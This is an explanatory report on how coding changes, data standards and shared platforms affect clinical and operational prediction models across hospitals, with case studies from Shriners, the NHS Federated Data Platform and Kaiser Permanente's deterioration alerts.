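American hospitals moved from the ninth edition of ICD to the tenth in 2015. A common data model can keep records comparable across the change if the old and new codes for an operation map to the same standard concept. At Shriners, only half of the ICD-9 procedure codes mapped to the same concept as an ICD-10 code.

Suppose surgeons lengthen one child's jaw in 2014 and another's in 2016, and the records use two different codes with no standard concept in common. A simple model gives each code its own column, with a 1 for patients who have the code and a 0 for everyone else. The same operation then has two columns, so the model has to estimate its effect twice, with fewer patients each time.

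The old code also indicates roughly when the operation took place. If the model is meant to identify children with a psychiatric diagnosis, those who had surgery in 2014 have had two more years to receive one. The model could therefore learn to treat the old code, but not the new one, as a sign of psychiatric problems. Children who have the operation today will never have the old code, so what the model learned from it will not help them.

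The half of the codes that match may be the common ones, in which case they cover more than half of the operations. Some of the other codes may also correctly have no match. ICD-10 is more detailed, so an old code can be broader than any of the new ones. Clinicians then have to decide which codes to treat as equivalent.

In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of a more drastic change. A Boston hospital replaced its intensive care record system in 2008, and every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for example, went from 211 to 220045. The researchers trained models to predict deaths in intensive care, using all the data from before each test year. With the original codes, the AUROC of a random forest, a common type of model, fell by as much as 0.29. When experts had first grouped the 181 codes into 68 clinical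 concepts, the largest fall was 0.06. Software that grouped the codes automatically by name did not prevent the random forest's decline, though it helped some other models. The ICD change at Shriners should do less damage, because half of the old procedure codes have a match.

### Accuracy with original and standard codes

Marteau and colleagues tested how standard codes affected predictive models, using data from patients with craniofacial microsomia, a condition in which the ear, jaw and nearby parts of the face are underdeveloped from birth. They trained three types of decision-tree model to identify which patients had a psychiatric diagnosis, based on the patients' other diagnoses and their procedures. Each type was trained first on the original codes and then on OMOP's standard codes. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the patients into five groups and tests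 a model on each group after training it on the other four.

The mean AUROC was 71.3% with the original codes and 70.0% with the OMOP codes. It was lower still when the researchers merged OMOP codes into broader groups, probably because the groups lost useful detail. They describe the difference between the original and OMOP codes as not significant, but the text doesn't include the number of patients or a margin of error. The result suggests that standardising the codes reduced performance only slightly on this task.

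Standardisation had little chance to help in this test. Cross-validation mixes patients from different years, so the old and new ICD codes would normally appear in both the training and the test groups, and a model can cope with a split code if it has trained on both halves. A harder test would train on patients from before 2015 and test on later ones, much as Nestor and colleagues did with the 2008 change. The researchers also had only part of the Shriners database for this condition, so they could not compare hospitals. Their result therefore does not show whether a model transfers better between hospitals when both use standard codes.

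Two studies from 2026 also compared original and standardised records of the same patients. Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026), in *PORTER*, used data from the Toronto children's hospital where staff rarely entered a code for hyperkalaemia. Lee, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Before Training*, converted a Boston hospital's records to CLIF, a common format for intensive care data. These are the AUROCs, along with those from Shriners:

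| Prediction | Original records | Standardised records |
|---|---|---|
| Shriners: psychiatric diagnosis | 0.713 | 0.700 |
| Toronto: average of 74 predictions | 0.873 | 0.884 |
| Boston: death or continued stay | 0.877 | 0.887 |
| Boston: need for organ support | 0.926 | 0.917 |
| Boston: abnormal laboratory results | 0.729 | 0.735 |
| Boston: abnormal vital signs | 0.711 | 0.743 |

Most of the differences are small, and they go in both directions. In Toronto, OMOP reduced about 106,000 local concepts to 15,500, which may have helped by giving the model more examples of each. The conversion in Boston was more drastic, reducing 17,752 distinct entries to 397 and dropping some kinds of event. Within organ support, the AUROC for one outcome, the start of haemodialysis, fell by 0.050, a larger loss than the average suggests. A health system should therefore check each prediction it cares about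 separately.

Broader groups of codes can also help in some settings. *Standard Vocabularies to Improve Machine Learning Model Transferability*, a study of infections after surgery, grouped codes because hospitals that share a code system may still choose different codes for the same condition. Its researchers caution that the benefit may not extend to other uses. Grouping seems most likely to help when the codes in the training data differ from those in the patient records on which the hospital will use the model.

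### Moving a model to another hospital

The closest recent study to a direct test of transfer is Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*. They used seven public datasets, four from the United States and one each from the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. They prepared the records in three ways and trained models either on one dataset or on all seven together. These are the average AUROCs:

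| Form of the records | Trained on one dataset | Trained on all seven |
|---|---|---|
| 48 variables matched by hand | 0.780 | 0.774 |
| Local codes, not matched | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| Text, translated into English | 0.776 | 0.788 |

Matching by hand gave slightly better results than local codes, but only the text models benefited from the extra data. The text model in the table had an advantage because it could also use records from before intensive care, but a second text model without them improved by a similar amount, from 0.767 to 0.785.

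Hur and colleagues then trained models on one dataset and adapted them to another using 10% of its training data. The hand-matched and text models did about equally well. This part of the study left out the unmatched codes, so it shows that text can replace matching by hand, but not how much either improves transfer. An ordinary model cannot use codes it has never seen, which may be why researchers seldom include unmatched codes in transfer tests.

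Even two OMOP databases can have little in common. When Guo and colleagues moved an ordinary model from Toronto to data from a Boston hospital for adults, it had to discard 69% of the events because their combinations of code and value were not in its training data. Differences in values were only part of the cause, since *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026), which also moved models from Toronto to Boston, reports that more than 85% of the events that consisted of a code alone were unfamiliar. Some of this must reflect the difference between treating children and treating adults.

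Guo and colleagues' model, PORTER, reads the names of events as text, which lets it avoid discarding them. Its average AUROC in Boston was 0.823, compared with 0.810 for the ordinary model and 0.848 for one trained in Boston. Mapping still helped, however. PORTER's AUROC fell from 0.884 to 0.848 when the researchers gave it the Toronto patients' records under their local names instead of the OMOP names it had trained on.

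Careful mapping by experts does not remove the loss either. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) covers 122,251 intensive care stays in three American health systems, all converted to CLIF. Gradient-boosted trees, the type of model in the second version of Epic's sepsis tool, had an average AUROC of 0.793 in the system where they were trained and 0.715 in the others. For a newer type of model, which first learns to predict the next event in a patient's record, the average fell only from 0.810 to 0.785. The paper does not make clear whether this model's final training step used patients from the receiving system, which would have made its task easier.

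There was no comparison with unconverted records, so it is unknown how much larger the losses would have been without CLIF. Burkhart and colleagues attribute the remaining losses to differences in patients, treatment, workflow and how often staff take measurements. The loss was more severe in *When Validation Fails*, a 2025 study that limited a blood pressure model to 16 inputs with identical definitions in two databases and no missing values. At the new site, the model's predictions were still worse than predicting the average for every patient.

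Training the gradient-boosted trees on all three systems' records raised their AUROC by only 0.002 over training on local data. Shared training helped most where local data were scarce, and locally trained versions of the newer model generally matched the shared version after several thousand examples. A large hospital can collect that many for common problems such as low blood pressure, but a children's hospital that treats a rare facial condition may never do so, and it has more to gain from sharing records with the rest of its system.

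## Predicting length of stay across hospitals

Most of the models in those transfer tests predict clinical events, such as low blood pressure or death. Hospitals also use models to plan their work, for example by predicting how long each patient will stay. If a bed manager knows in the morning that twelve patients will probably leave by evening, the hospital can accept twelve new ones, book transport and decide how many nurses the night shift needs.

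A length-of-stay model depends on admission and discharge times, ward transfers, department names and discharge destinations. Clinical tools use these data less, and hospitals can record all of them differently. When a patient moves from surgery to a rehabilitation unit, one hospital may record a single 28-day admission, while another records an 8-day admission followed by a 20-day one. When a patient goes back to a nursing home, one hospital may record the destination as "home" and another may record it as "care facility". The hospitals in Israel's Kineret network had 1,852 department codes in their older EHR alone.

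### Two meanings of "discharge"

Suppose a health system owns two hospitals, Northside and Southside. Northside records the discharge time when the doctor signs the discharge order, while Southside records it when the patient leaves the ward. At both hospitals, doctors sign most orders at about 11:00, and patients leave at about 16:00, once they have their medicines and a ride home.

The system trains one model on equal numbers of patients from both hospitals. Half of the discharge times in the training data are around 11:00 and half around 16:00, so the model predicts 13:30 for a typical patient. Ten patients are due to go home from each hospital today, so the bed managers tell twenty new patients to come at 14:00. All twenty beds are occupied until 16:00 and then need cleaning.

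Adding the hospital's name as an input would fix the predictions for Southside but make those for Northside worse. Northside's predicted time would move to 11:00, which matches its records but is five hours before the bed is free. Local validation would not catch this error, because the test would use the same discharge times as the training. Ward transfer records could reveal it, because the gap between one patient's recorded discharge and the next patient's arrival in the bed would usually be about an hour at Southside but about six hours at Northside.

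The difference can be several days if a patient needs further care after leaving hospital. Nuffield Trust's *Delayed discharges from hospital* reports that a lack of capacity in those services was the leading cause of delays in England from January to August 2026, affecting nearly 3,740 patients a week among those who had stayed at least seven days. England's official statistics, *Timeliness of acute hospital discharges for March 2026* (2026), report the average number of days between a patient's "discharge ready date" and the actual discharge. A health system that stored both dates could predict separately when patients will be ready to leave and when their beds will be free.

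### An American model in an Italian hospital

In *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026) applied CLMBR-T-Base, a model pretrained on records from Stanford Medicine in California, to patients at the Maugeri hospital in Pavia, Italy. They used the model unchanged to condense each patient's record into 768 numbers, called an embedding. They then trained new models on Maugeri's data to predict length of stay from those numbers.

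Maugeri's records were in OMOP, but the Stanford model covers only the 26,249 codes most common at Stanford, while Maugeri's database has hundreds of thousands. When the model lacked a code, the researchers' software searched OMOP's tables for an equivalent or broader code, up to three levels away. For instance, a fracture of one part of the thigh bone might be recoded as a fracture of the thigh bone. The software found a match for 98% of diagnosis codes, 75% of procedure codes and 69% of laboratory codes, but only 36% of drug codes. Nicora and colleagues suggest that the drug figure is low because drug lists are very detailed and European and American drug standards differ.

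The study covered 81,371 admissions between 2012 and 2025 and left out palliative care, day-hospital visits and stays of less than 24 hours. Each prediction used what staff had recorded by midnight on the day of admission and any earlier stays at Maugeri. For comparison, the researchers trained models on counts of each code. They also built a baseline that used only age, sex, department and the number of admissions in the previous six months.

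They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in length of stay that a model accounts for. A model with an R² of 0 does no better than predicting the average for everyone, and a model with an R² of 1 is perfect. They calculated R² on the logarithm of the stay, so predicting twice the true length counts as the same error for short and long stays. The best model with embeddings had an R² of 0.705, compared with 0.685 for the best model with counts and 0.5 for the baseline. The median error was 3.0 days with embeddings and 3.1 with counts.

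The researchers also trained separate models for four groups of departments. These are the results with embeddings:

| Departments | Median stay (days) | R² | Median error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 11 | 0.71 | 3.0 |
| Surgery | 2 | 0.57 | 0.3 |
| General | 6 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| Oncology | 7 | 0.16 | 2.6 |
| Rehabilitation | 22 | 0.33 | 6.5 |

The overall R² is higher than that of any single group, probably because it also reflects the hospital-wide model's ability to predict that rehabilitation patients stay longer than surgical ones, which a bed manager already knows. The small error in surgery is also less impressive because the middle half of surgical stays lasted two to three days, leaving little variation to predict.

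The Stanford embeddings offered only a modest advantage over counts. Counts did slightly better in rehabilitation and oncology, and also did better for patients with several admissions (an R² of 0.68 against 0.62), who made up more than half of the test cases. The embeddings had a clearer lead when the researchers trained on older admissions and tested on those from the pandemic onwards, with an R² of 0.65 against 0.61.

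The comparison may also have disadvantaged the count models. For earlier admissions, they could use only the codes kept in the mapping, so a model with access to all of Maugeri's drug codes might have done better. The paper does not address whether staff added some diagnoses later but dated them to admission, which is also a risk with Kineret's research copy. Nicora and colleagues conclude that the errors are still too large for clinical use and that results from one hospital may not apply to others.

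### UCI Health's single platform

Maugeri kept its own systems and translated their contents, whereas UCI Health, an academic health system in Southern California, moved its hospitals onto one platform. In December 2024 UCI Health brought in four newly acquired hospitals, opened a new $1.2 billion hospital and switched from a shared installation of Epic to its own, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UCI Health builds team to productize AI projects*. It had roughly 350 beds before the expansion and now has 1,461.

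Mayil Dharmarajan, who runs data and analytics at UCI, told Becker's Hospital Review that having its own Epic installation lets UCI choose which features to add and make more use of FHIR, so that it can build analytics into daily work. The priority now is to turn AI pilots into supported tools. Dharmarajan is also creating a catalogue of the available data and hiring people who can translate between hospital managers and analysts. This helps with length of stay because a manager who asks when patients leave may not know which discharge time the analyst will use.

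For length of stay, UCI has been building its own language model on internal servers. Deepti Pandita, its chief medical information officer, predicts in Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, 'yes,' to AI at UCI Health?* that the model "will be a game changer", but it was still in testing at the time. UCI Health's *Lessons learned while implementing artificial intelligence* credits Pandita's work with shortening the average stay but gives no figures and does not attribute the change to AI. The numerical goal that Dharmarajan mentions is to cut routine requests for reports by 20% to 30% within six months.

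None of these sources reports a measured effect of the single platform or the AI on length of stay. Comparing average stays before and after December 2024 would not isolate that effect, because the four acquisitions and the new hospital also changed the mix of patients. UCI could follow each acquired hospital separately, adjust for how ill its patients were and introduce the tool at some hospitals before others. It would also need to check that staff at every hospital complete the discharge field at the same point, which a shared EHR does not guarantee.

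### England's Federated Data Platform

England's National Health Service (NHS) has adopted shared operational tools on a much larger scale. Its hospitals are run by public bodies called trusts, each responsible for one or more hospitals. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) describes the platform as an overlay on a trust's existing systems. Each trust has its own copy and controls the data in it. A consortium led by the American software company Palantir won the contract in 2023, and 139 trusts were live on the platform by the end of May 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026).

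Two tools on the NHS Federated Data Platform (FDP) help hospitals schedule operating theatres and plan discharges. In *Inside FDP*, Bartlett, who led the NHS England team that built the platform, explains how they work. When a scheduler cancels a theatre session, the platform immediately updates the linked waiting list and recovery bed. A discharge coordinator can confirm that transport, medicines and social care are ready, details previously kept in a spreadsheet. The platform can also run forecasting models, but Bartlett says this use is largely unexplored. The results so far therefore mainly concern shared data and task lists, not length-of-stay prediction.

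The tools use a common set of definitions called the Canonical Data Model, which is still being developed. NHS England's *Canonical Data Model (CDM)* listed it as a draft in April 2026, and Bartlett reports that the version running on the platform and the official standard do not yet fully match. Bartlett also describes a difference in recording that a data model cannot fix. At one London mental health trust, the children's service opened a new referral for every appointment, while other services used one for a patient's whole course of care. All of them used the same EHR and data model, but a count of referrals would have made the children's service look far busier than it was.

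### Extra operations

NHS England reports that the theatre tool's users had treated 111,589 additional patients by the end of March 2026. Squirrell (2026), in *How we revealed NHS England claims about Palantir's FDP delivering benefit*, sets out the calculation:

extra operations = operations since adoption − (weekly average in the six months before × weeks since adoption)

A hospital that went from 200 operations a week to 210 would be credited with 1,040 extra operations after two years, whatever caused the increase. The total would keep growing even if the hospital made no further improvement. An earlier NHS England total was 80,923, when 39 trusts were also using the tool.

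Squirrell works for Foxglove, a group that campaigns against Palantir's role in the NHS. Squirrell used freedom of information requests to obtain figures for 41 trusts, 13 of which had performed fewer operations since adopting the tool, 9,073 fewer in total. Squirrell accepts that this does not show that the tool caused the decline. NHS England now attaches a similar caution to its own before-and-after figures. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026), the UK's statistics watchdog, has secured a commitment to publish results for individual trusts.

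A study of two hospitals at Chelsea and Westminster, a London trust, used a stronger method. It compared use of theatre time after the scheduling tool arrived in January 2022 with a projection of the earlier trend. Use was 12.2% above the projection, according to Digital Health's *FDP digital scheduling tool improves theatre utilisation, finds study*, and bookings per session rose from 3.5 to 3.8 in six months. But staff could still use the old scheduling system, and the study did not measure how much they used the new one. An earlier announcement, NHS England's *Measuring the impact*, reported a 5.7% increase from what appears to be the same evaluation.

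The projection is also disputed. An article in the BMJ pointed out that the earlier period ended during the Omicron wave of Covid-19, when staff sickness and cancellations were severe, and that internal NHS data showed no meaningful difference between trusts with and without the tool. According to Digital Health's *Chelsea and Westminster FDP success 'flawed', finds analysis* (2026), Louis Mosley of Palantir replied that the projection used a 45-week trend and that the researchers had themselves flagged the Omicron problem. His reply is only partly convincing, because 45 weeks before the end of 2021 is February 2021, so the entire trend comes from the pandemic.

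### Fewer days of delay

NHS England compares the twelve months before and after adoption of the discharge tool, OPTICA. Among patients who stayed more than seven days, the average number of delay days fell by 13.58%. A delay day is one that a patient spends in hospital after staff have recorded them as fit to leave, so the figure depends on when staff record this. A patient who is recorded as fit on Monday and leaves on Friday has four delay days. If staff do not record this until Tuesday, the same patient has three, a fall of 25% even though they went home no sooner. It is unknown whether OPTICA changed when staff record patients as fit.

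The Health Foundation, a charity, compared trusts that had adopted OPTICA with trusts that had not. In a letter to the regulator, its chief executive, Dixon (2026), reports no meaningful difference in delays. Trusts with OPTICA had been improving slowly before they adopted it and continued at about the same rate, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect. NHS England's *Digital technology supporting faster discharge in the North East* describes a 37% fall in delay days for long-stay patients at the South Tyneside and Sunderland trust, but the Health Foundation found a marked deterioration there.

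The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Health Foundation analysis of the impact of the Optimised Patient Tracking* (2026) explains that the Health Foundation included all patients, while NHS England counted only stays of more than seven days. A benefit confined to longer stays could therefore be hard to see in the Health Foundation's results. But NHS England's figures cannot establish such a benefit, because they have no comparison group.

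Imperial College London's *The NHS Federated Data Platform Evaluation Strategy* (2026) sets out a fuller test of both tools, commissioned by NHS England. The researchers plan to estimate each trust's change in level and trend after adoption, then pool the estimates. Where public data allow, they will compare adopters with similar trusts that lack the tool. They will deliberately include trusts where adoption was slow, and check for missing data and changes in recording practice. Because trusts did not adopt the tools at random, even this design cannot prove cause and effect.

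The final report is due in April 2029. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that the government will start choosing a supplier for the next contract in the second half of 2027 and expects this to take 18 months. The government may therefore have to do most of the selection before the full results arrive.

### Who acts on the forecast

Bed managers and discharge coordinators, rather than doctors, often act on operational recommendations. For example, OPTICA's bed reports are for operational teams and hospital leaders, according to NHS England's *Discharge planning (OPTICA)*. In surgery, managers typically draw up theatre schedules months ahead and clinicians make the same-day changes, according to *Impact of digital surgery scheduling systems on the quality of preoperative care*.

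These decisions can still affect care. If a forecast shows too few free beds, a manager may postpone an operation that could have gone ahead. If it shows too many, new patients may wait in the emergency department or go to a ward whose nurses have less experience with their condition. Showing the manager a range for length of stay, such as two to six days, would make the uncertainty harder to overlook.

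Waiting lists carry a similar risk, since someone who checks only for duplicate entries might not notice that a patient's two entries are for different operations. The platform's inpatient tool flags entries that may no longer belong on the list, and staff had requested the removal of 87,842 patients by the end of March 2026. NHS England describes these removals as safe but does not say how many patients had to go back on the list.

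The platform can also act without a person's approval. Bartlett describes a rule that would start arranging a discharge as soon as a patient's record met certain criteria. Staff would then be "on the loop", overseeing the process rather than approving each action. If a patient worsened overnight and the record had not been updated, the rule could book transport for someone who should stay. A hospital could require the treating doctor or senior nurse to confirm that the patient is fit to leave before the booking is made. The hospital also needs to know what happens to patients after discharge, because sending them home too early would also shorten stays. Imperial College London will therefore examine readmissions in its evaluation where the data allow.

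## Nurses who screen deterioration alerts at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, an American organisation that insures patients and runs hospitals, has a nurse check each deterioration alert before it reaches the ward. Its Advance Alert Monitor estimates every hour how likely each ward patient is to deteriorate within the next 12 hours. Deterioration means death on the ward or an unplanned move to intensive care. The nurse works at another site and may cover 21 hospitals, all in Northern California.

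The model, described in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020), is a logistic regression, like the first version of Epic's sepsis tool. Kaiser's researchers trained it on 649,418 stays at these same hospitals between 2010 and 2013. Its inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses and time spent in hospital. It does not score patients who are in intensive care or receiving only comfort care.

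The model sends an alert when a patient's estimated risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours reaches 8%. At that threshold its sensitivity is 49%, so ward staff have to spot about half of all deteriorations without its help. It raises one new alert a day for every 35 patients, and its AUROC is 0.82.

### One alert, from score to decision

When a patient crosses the alert threshold, the remote nurse sees the alert on a dashboard and reads the patient's chart. If the chart also suggests deterioration, the nurse calls the rapid-response nurse at the patient's hospital, and the two review the case together. The rapid-response nurse does a structured bedside assessment and contacts the patient's physician. The physician can start a rescue protocol, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. The rescue protocol may include a move to intensive care.

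Clinicians who do not escalate a patient's care at the first assessment can still do so later. Slides from Kaiser Permanente describe an example patient, Roger, whose alert comes six hours after admission. A rapid-response nurse, the bedside nurse and the covering doctor examine him and write down what would justify escalating his care. At seven the next morning, the new rapid-response nurse finds him still confused and breathing worse, and asks for a blood test that shows he is retaining carbon dioxide. An hour later the nurse calls the intensive care team, who agree to admit him.

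The five questions from the background section have these answers:

1. *Who sees the output?* The remote nurse sees it first, then the rapid-response nurse, then the physician. The system does not show scores to ward staff.
2. *When do they see it?* They see it up to 12 hours before the expected deterioration. The rapid-response nurse has three hours to act, according to AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile by the US government's healthcare research agency.
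3. *What must they do?* The rapid-response nurse must assess the patient and go over the treatment plan with the physician, who decides whether to change it.
4. *What happens if nobody responds?* The remote nurse checks the chart later to make sure the evaluation took place. AHRQ does not specify whom the nurse should call if it did not.
5. *What is recorded?* The rapid-response nurse enters the assessment and any intervention in the EHR using a standard phrase, which makes late or missing responses easy to count.

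AHRQ reports that rapid-response nurses have consistently documented a response within the required three hours more than 90% of the time, but a hurried assessment could count towards that figure as much as a careful one. Neither AHRQ nor Escobar and colleagues report how many alerts the remote nurses dismiss, or how often those patients later deteriorate. A health system that copied the design would need both numbers to know whether its screening was safe.

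### Why ward staff do not see the scores

*Piloting electronic medical record-based early detection of inpatient deterioration in community hospitals* describes Kaiser's initial approach, a two-hospital pilot intended to give scores directly to hospital physicians in real time. The scores appeared on their EHR dashboards and updated every six hours. When Kaiser extended the system to its other 19 hospitals, it removed the scores from those dashboards and had the remote nurses screen the alerts first, as Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020) describe in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*.

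Kaiser Permanente had nurses screen the alerts mainly to prevent alert fatigue. Escobar and colleagues cite an earlier study of an automated warning score in which clinicians complained of excessive alerts and ward nurses largely ignored the score. In a more recent trial, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, clinicians could choose whether to review a patient after an alert. They reassessed or treated only 48.4% of the 2,906 patients within 24 hours.

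The other purpose was to have every hospital respond to alerts in the same way. A score on a dashboard helps only if someone looks at it and knows what to do next, which could vary between hospitals or shifts. Paulson and colleagues report that the programme standardised rapid-response staffing, rescue procedures and palliative care across the network.

Hiding the scores may also help prevent false reassurance. The model misses about half of deteriorations, so a nurse who saw a low score might worry less about a patient who looked unwell. However, the remote nurse can also be falsely reassured, because the chart may not yet contain what a colleague at the bedside can see.

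### Nurses, cost and the shared record

The system generates about 16,000 alerts a year, according to Paulson and colleagues. That is about 44 a day, or two for each hospital. A hospital working alone would need a nurse on duty around the clock to screen its two daily alerts, whereas the central team receives about two an hour. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that many hospitals may not be able to afford the arrangement without a network to share it.

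The bedside response takes more staff time. AHRQ reports that Kaiser decided each hospital needed the equivalent of 4.2 full-time nurses for it. If each works 40 hours a week, that is enough to keep one nurse on duty for all 168 hours of the week, with no allowance for holidays or illness. Across 21 hospitals, this is about 88 full-time posts, not counting the remote team. These nurses have no regular patients of their own, but they also check on other high-risk patients, so only part of their cost is due to the alerts. A charitable foundation helped to pay for the pilot, and Kaiser funded the rest. AHRQ gives no total cost.

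All 21 hospitals have used Epic's EHR since 2010. This lets the model draw on the same inputs everywhere, remote nurses read any patient's chart in a familiar layout, and Kaiser count responses by searching for one standard phrase. In a system with five EHRs, the remote nurses would need access to and training in all five, and engineers would have to map the model's inputs separately for each one.

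Kaiser's hospitals still had data problems despite sharing an EHR. Kaiser moved the score calculation between servers and finally into Epic's software. This changed the threshold number nurses saw, even though it stood for the same risk. The researchers also excluded 17,042 of 633,430 stays from their evaluation because they could not tell which hospital the patient had been in.

### The 2020 evaluation

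Kaiser introduced the programme at the 19 remaining hospitals one or a few at a time between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues, nearly all of them Kaiser employees, evaluated the results up to the end of February 2019. They left out the two pilot hospitals, which AHRQ's profile mistakenly describes as the intervention group.

The researchers used past records to calculate the score that each patient would have had in every hour of their stay. If a patient crossed the threshold before the hospital had the programme, the stay went into the comparison group, and the researchers counted 30 days from when the alert would have gone out. They recalculated scores the same way for patients in hospital after the programme began, so that both groups met the same definition.

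The Kaiser comparison is fairer than the one in the cardiac arrest trial because it grouped patients by hospital and date. The cardiac arrest trial compared patients whose clinicians responded to an alert with patients whose clinicians did not. Clinicians may have had good reasons to treat those patients differently, and a patient who died soon after the alert had less time to receive a response.

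Of 548,838 ward stays, 43,949 reached the alert threshold: 15,487 with the programme running and 28,462 without it. These are stays, not patients, although Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020) calls them patients. In the intervention group, 15.8% died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% in the comparison group. The researchers then adjusted for age, illness, time trends and other differences. A relative risk below 1 means that the outcome was less common with the programme:

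| Outcome within 30 days | Stays with an alert: adjusted relative risk (95% interval) | Stays without an alert: adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02) |
| Admission to intensive care | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.98) | 0.94 (0.89 to 0.99) |
| Alive, at home and not readmitted | 1.04 (1.02 to 1.06) | 1.00 (0.99 to 1.00) |

The researchers included patients without an alert to check whether the extra attention to others had harmed them. Their death rate did not rise, though they left hospital very slightly later.

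Escobar and colleagues estimated the benefit at 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 ward stays, or 520 a year. These two figures do not quite match, because a rate of 3.0 per 1,000 across about 153,000 ward stays a year gives roughly 460 deaths. The estimated fall in mortality of 3.8 percentage points among some 12,300 stays with an alert each year gives a similar number. The researchers may have applied the rate to all admissions, including those that went straight to intensive care, which would give about 516. Both 460 and 520 fall within the 95% interval of 209 to 831.

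### What a staggered start can establish

Kaiser started the programme at different hospitals at different times. In January 2018, seven hospitals had it and twelve did not, so a change that affected the whole region would have shown up in both groups. If every hospital had started on the same day and Kaiser had compared deaths in the year before with deaths in the year after, a mild flu season or a better treatment in the second year would have looked like a benefit of the programme. The analysis also accounted for lasting differences between hospitals, so a hospital with unusually sick patients would not distort the result by joining early or late.

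Unadjusted mortality after an alert fell at all 19 hospitals, by 1 to 14 percentage points. That consistency is reassuring, but the first six hospitals supplied 76% of the intervention group, while the last six, which all started on or after 13 November 2018, supplied only 7%.

The figures for the late starters may also be too favourable. The researchers counted patients as alive if their outcome at 30 days was unknown, and follow-up seems to have ended in February 2019, when every hospital had the programme. The intervention group alone may therefore be missing some deaths that followed the final month's alerts. About 1,000 stays with an alert would fall in that month, too few to explain much of the overall difference.

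Full randomisation would have given stronger evidence. Kaiser randomised the starting order of only the first three hospitals, which it chose for having the highest expected numbers of deaths and deteriorations. It scheduled the other 16 according to geography and when the teams setting up the programme were available. If hospitals that were already improving tended to start earlier, the analysis could overstate the programme's effect. Adjusting for recorded differences between patients would not fully correct this.

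Randomising individual patients would have compared people in the same hospital at the same time, but Kaiser had neither the technical means nor the approval to do it. Escobar and colleagues point to a smaller trial elsewhere that randomised patients. In that trial, alerts shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths or admissions to intensive care.

### The model and the rest of the programme

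When a Kaiser hospital joined, it received the alerts, the remote nurses, round-the-clock rapid-response nurses, staff training and new procedures for rescue and palliative care. The evaluation compared this whole package with usual care, so the relative risk of 0.84 cannot be attributed to the model alone. A nurse with no other patients who visits the sickest people on the wards might prevent deaths even with a simple paper score. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) rated the study's risk of bias as moderate and found that none of the trials it assessed had controlled for such accompanying changes.

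The researchers looked for a change in care that might explain the lower mortality. They found no clinically significant differences in treatment, vital-sign measurements or decisions about resuscitation, though fewer patients died without a referral to palliative care. They accept that a broad change in hospital culture might be responsible. The death rate hardly changed among patients without alerts, so a general improvement in care is unlikely to explain the whole result. But these patients' admissions to intensive care fell by 6%, which suggests that something besides the alerts was also changing, perhaps because the rapid-response nurses were visiting them too.

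Early figures in Kaiser Permanente's slides also show changes that a prediction model could not make by itself. At the first three hospitals, staff had documented a decision-maker for 76% to 95% of patients with the programme, compared with 40% to 47% of matched patients without it. The decision-maker is presumably the person who would speak for the patient if necessary. Kaiser's publicity describes the system as "responsible for saving" lives, but the paper reports only an association.

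Kaiser could have measured what the model adds by giving some hospitals the same nurses and procedures but using a simpler score to choose the patients. It could also have measured the effect of screening by sending a random half of the alerts straight to the rapid-response nurses.

A Stanford study, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024), used another method, regression discontinuity, to separate the effect of an alert from changes in the hospital as a whole. It covered 9,938 patients in a hospital that used Epic's deterioration index. The method compares patients just above an alert threshold with those just below it, who are nearly as ill. Both groups have the same hospital, staff and training, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert and the response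 to it.

In the study, the alerts reduced the combined risk of a rapid-response call, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The study could not separate the model's effect from that of the joint review by nurses and physicians that each alert prompted. Kaiser could apply the same method to patients on either side of its 8% threshold, but it would need to measure a different outcome because its alerts are meant to bring in the rapid-response nurse.

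### Later results and other ways to route an alert

Kaiser still runs the programme and ranks its hospitals on it. The intensive care nurses at its Antioch hospital have come first six years in a row, according to Kaiser Permanente's *A model of excellence* (2025). *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management* summarises a later evaluation, which covered 11,723 cases and controls at all 21 hospitals. The summary reports that the programme supported earlier care and more uniform procedures, but gives no new estimate of deaths avoided.

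The closest recent comparison is RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, which sends alerts directly to rapid-response teams, without a nurse screening them first. Its 11 hospitals use a modified version of Epic's deterioration index, recalculated every 15 minutes. A score above 60 sends a notification to the team's mobile devices (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). Among 23,132 high-risk patients, deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The adjusted odds of death fell by 18%, which is a fall in relative risk of about 14% at that starting rate, close to Kaiser's 16%.

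These results do not show that the screening nurses are unnecessary. The two studies measured deaths over different periods, and the New Jersey figures appear to come from a before-and-after comparison. The New Jersey researchers also credit training, greater awareness and alerts together. Automatic notifications did not guarantee a visit. Rapid-response activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of high-risk stays, so more than 60% still had none. Some teams may have looked at the chart and reasonably decided not to go. At Kaiser, a remote nurse would check that someone had assessed the patient and recorded the result.

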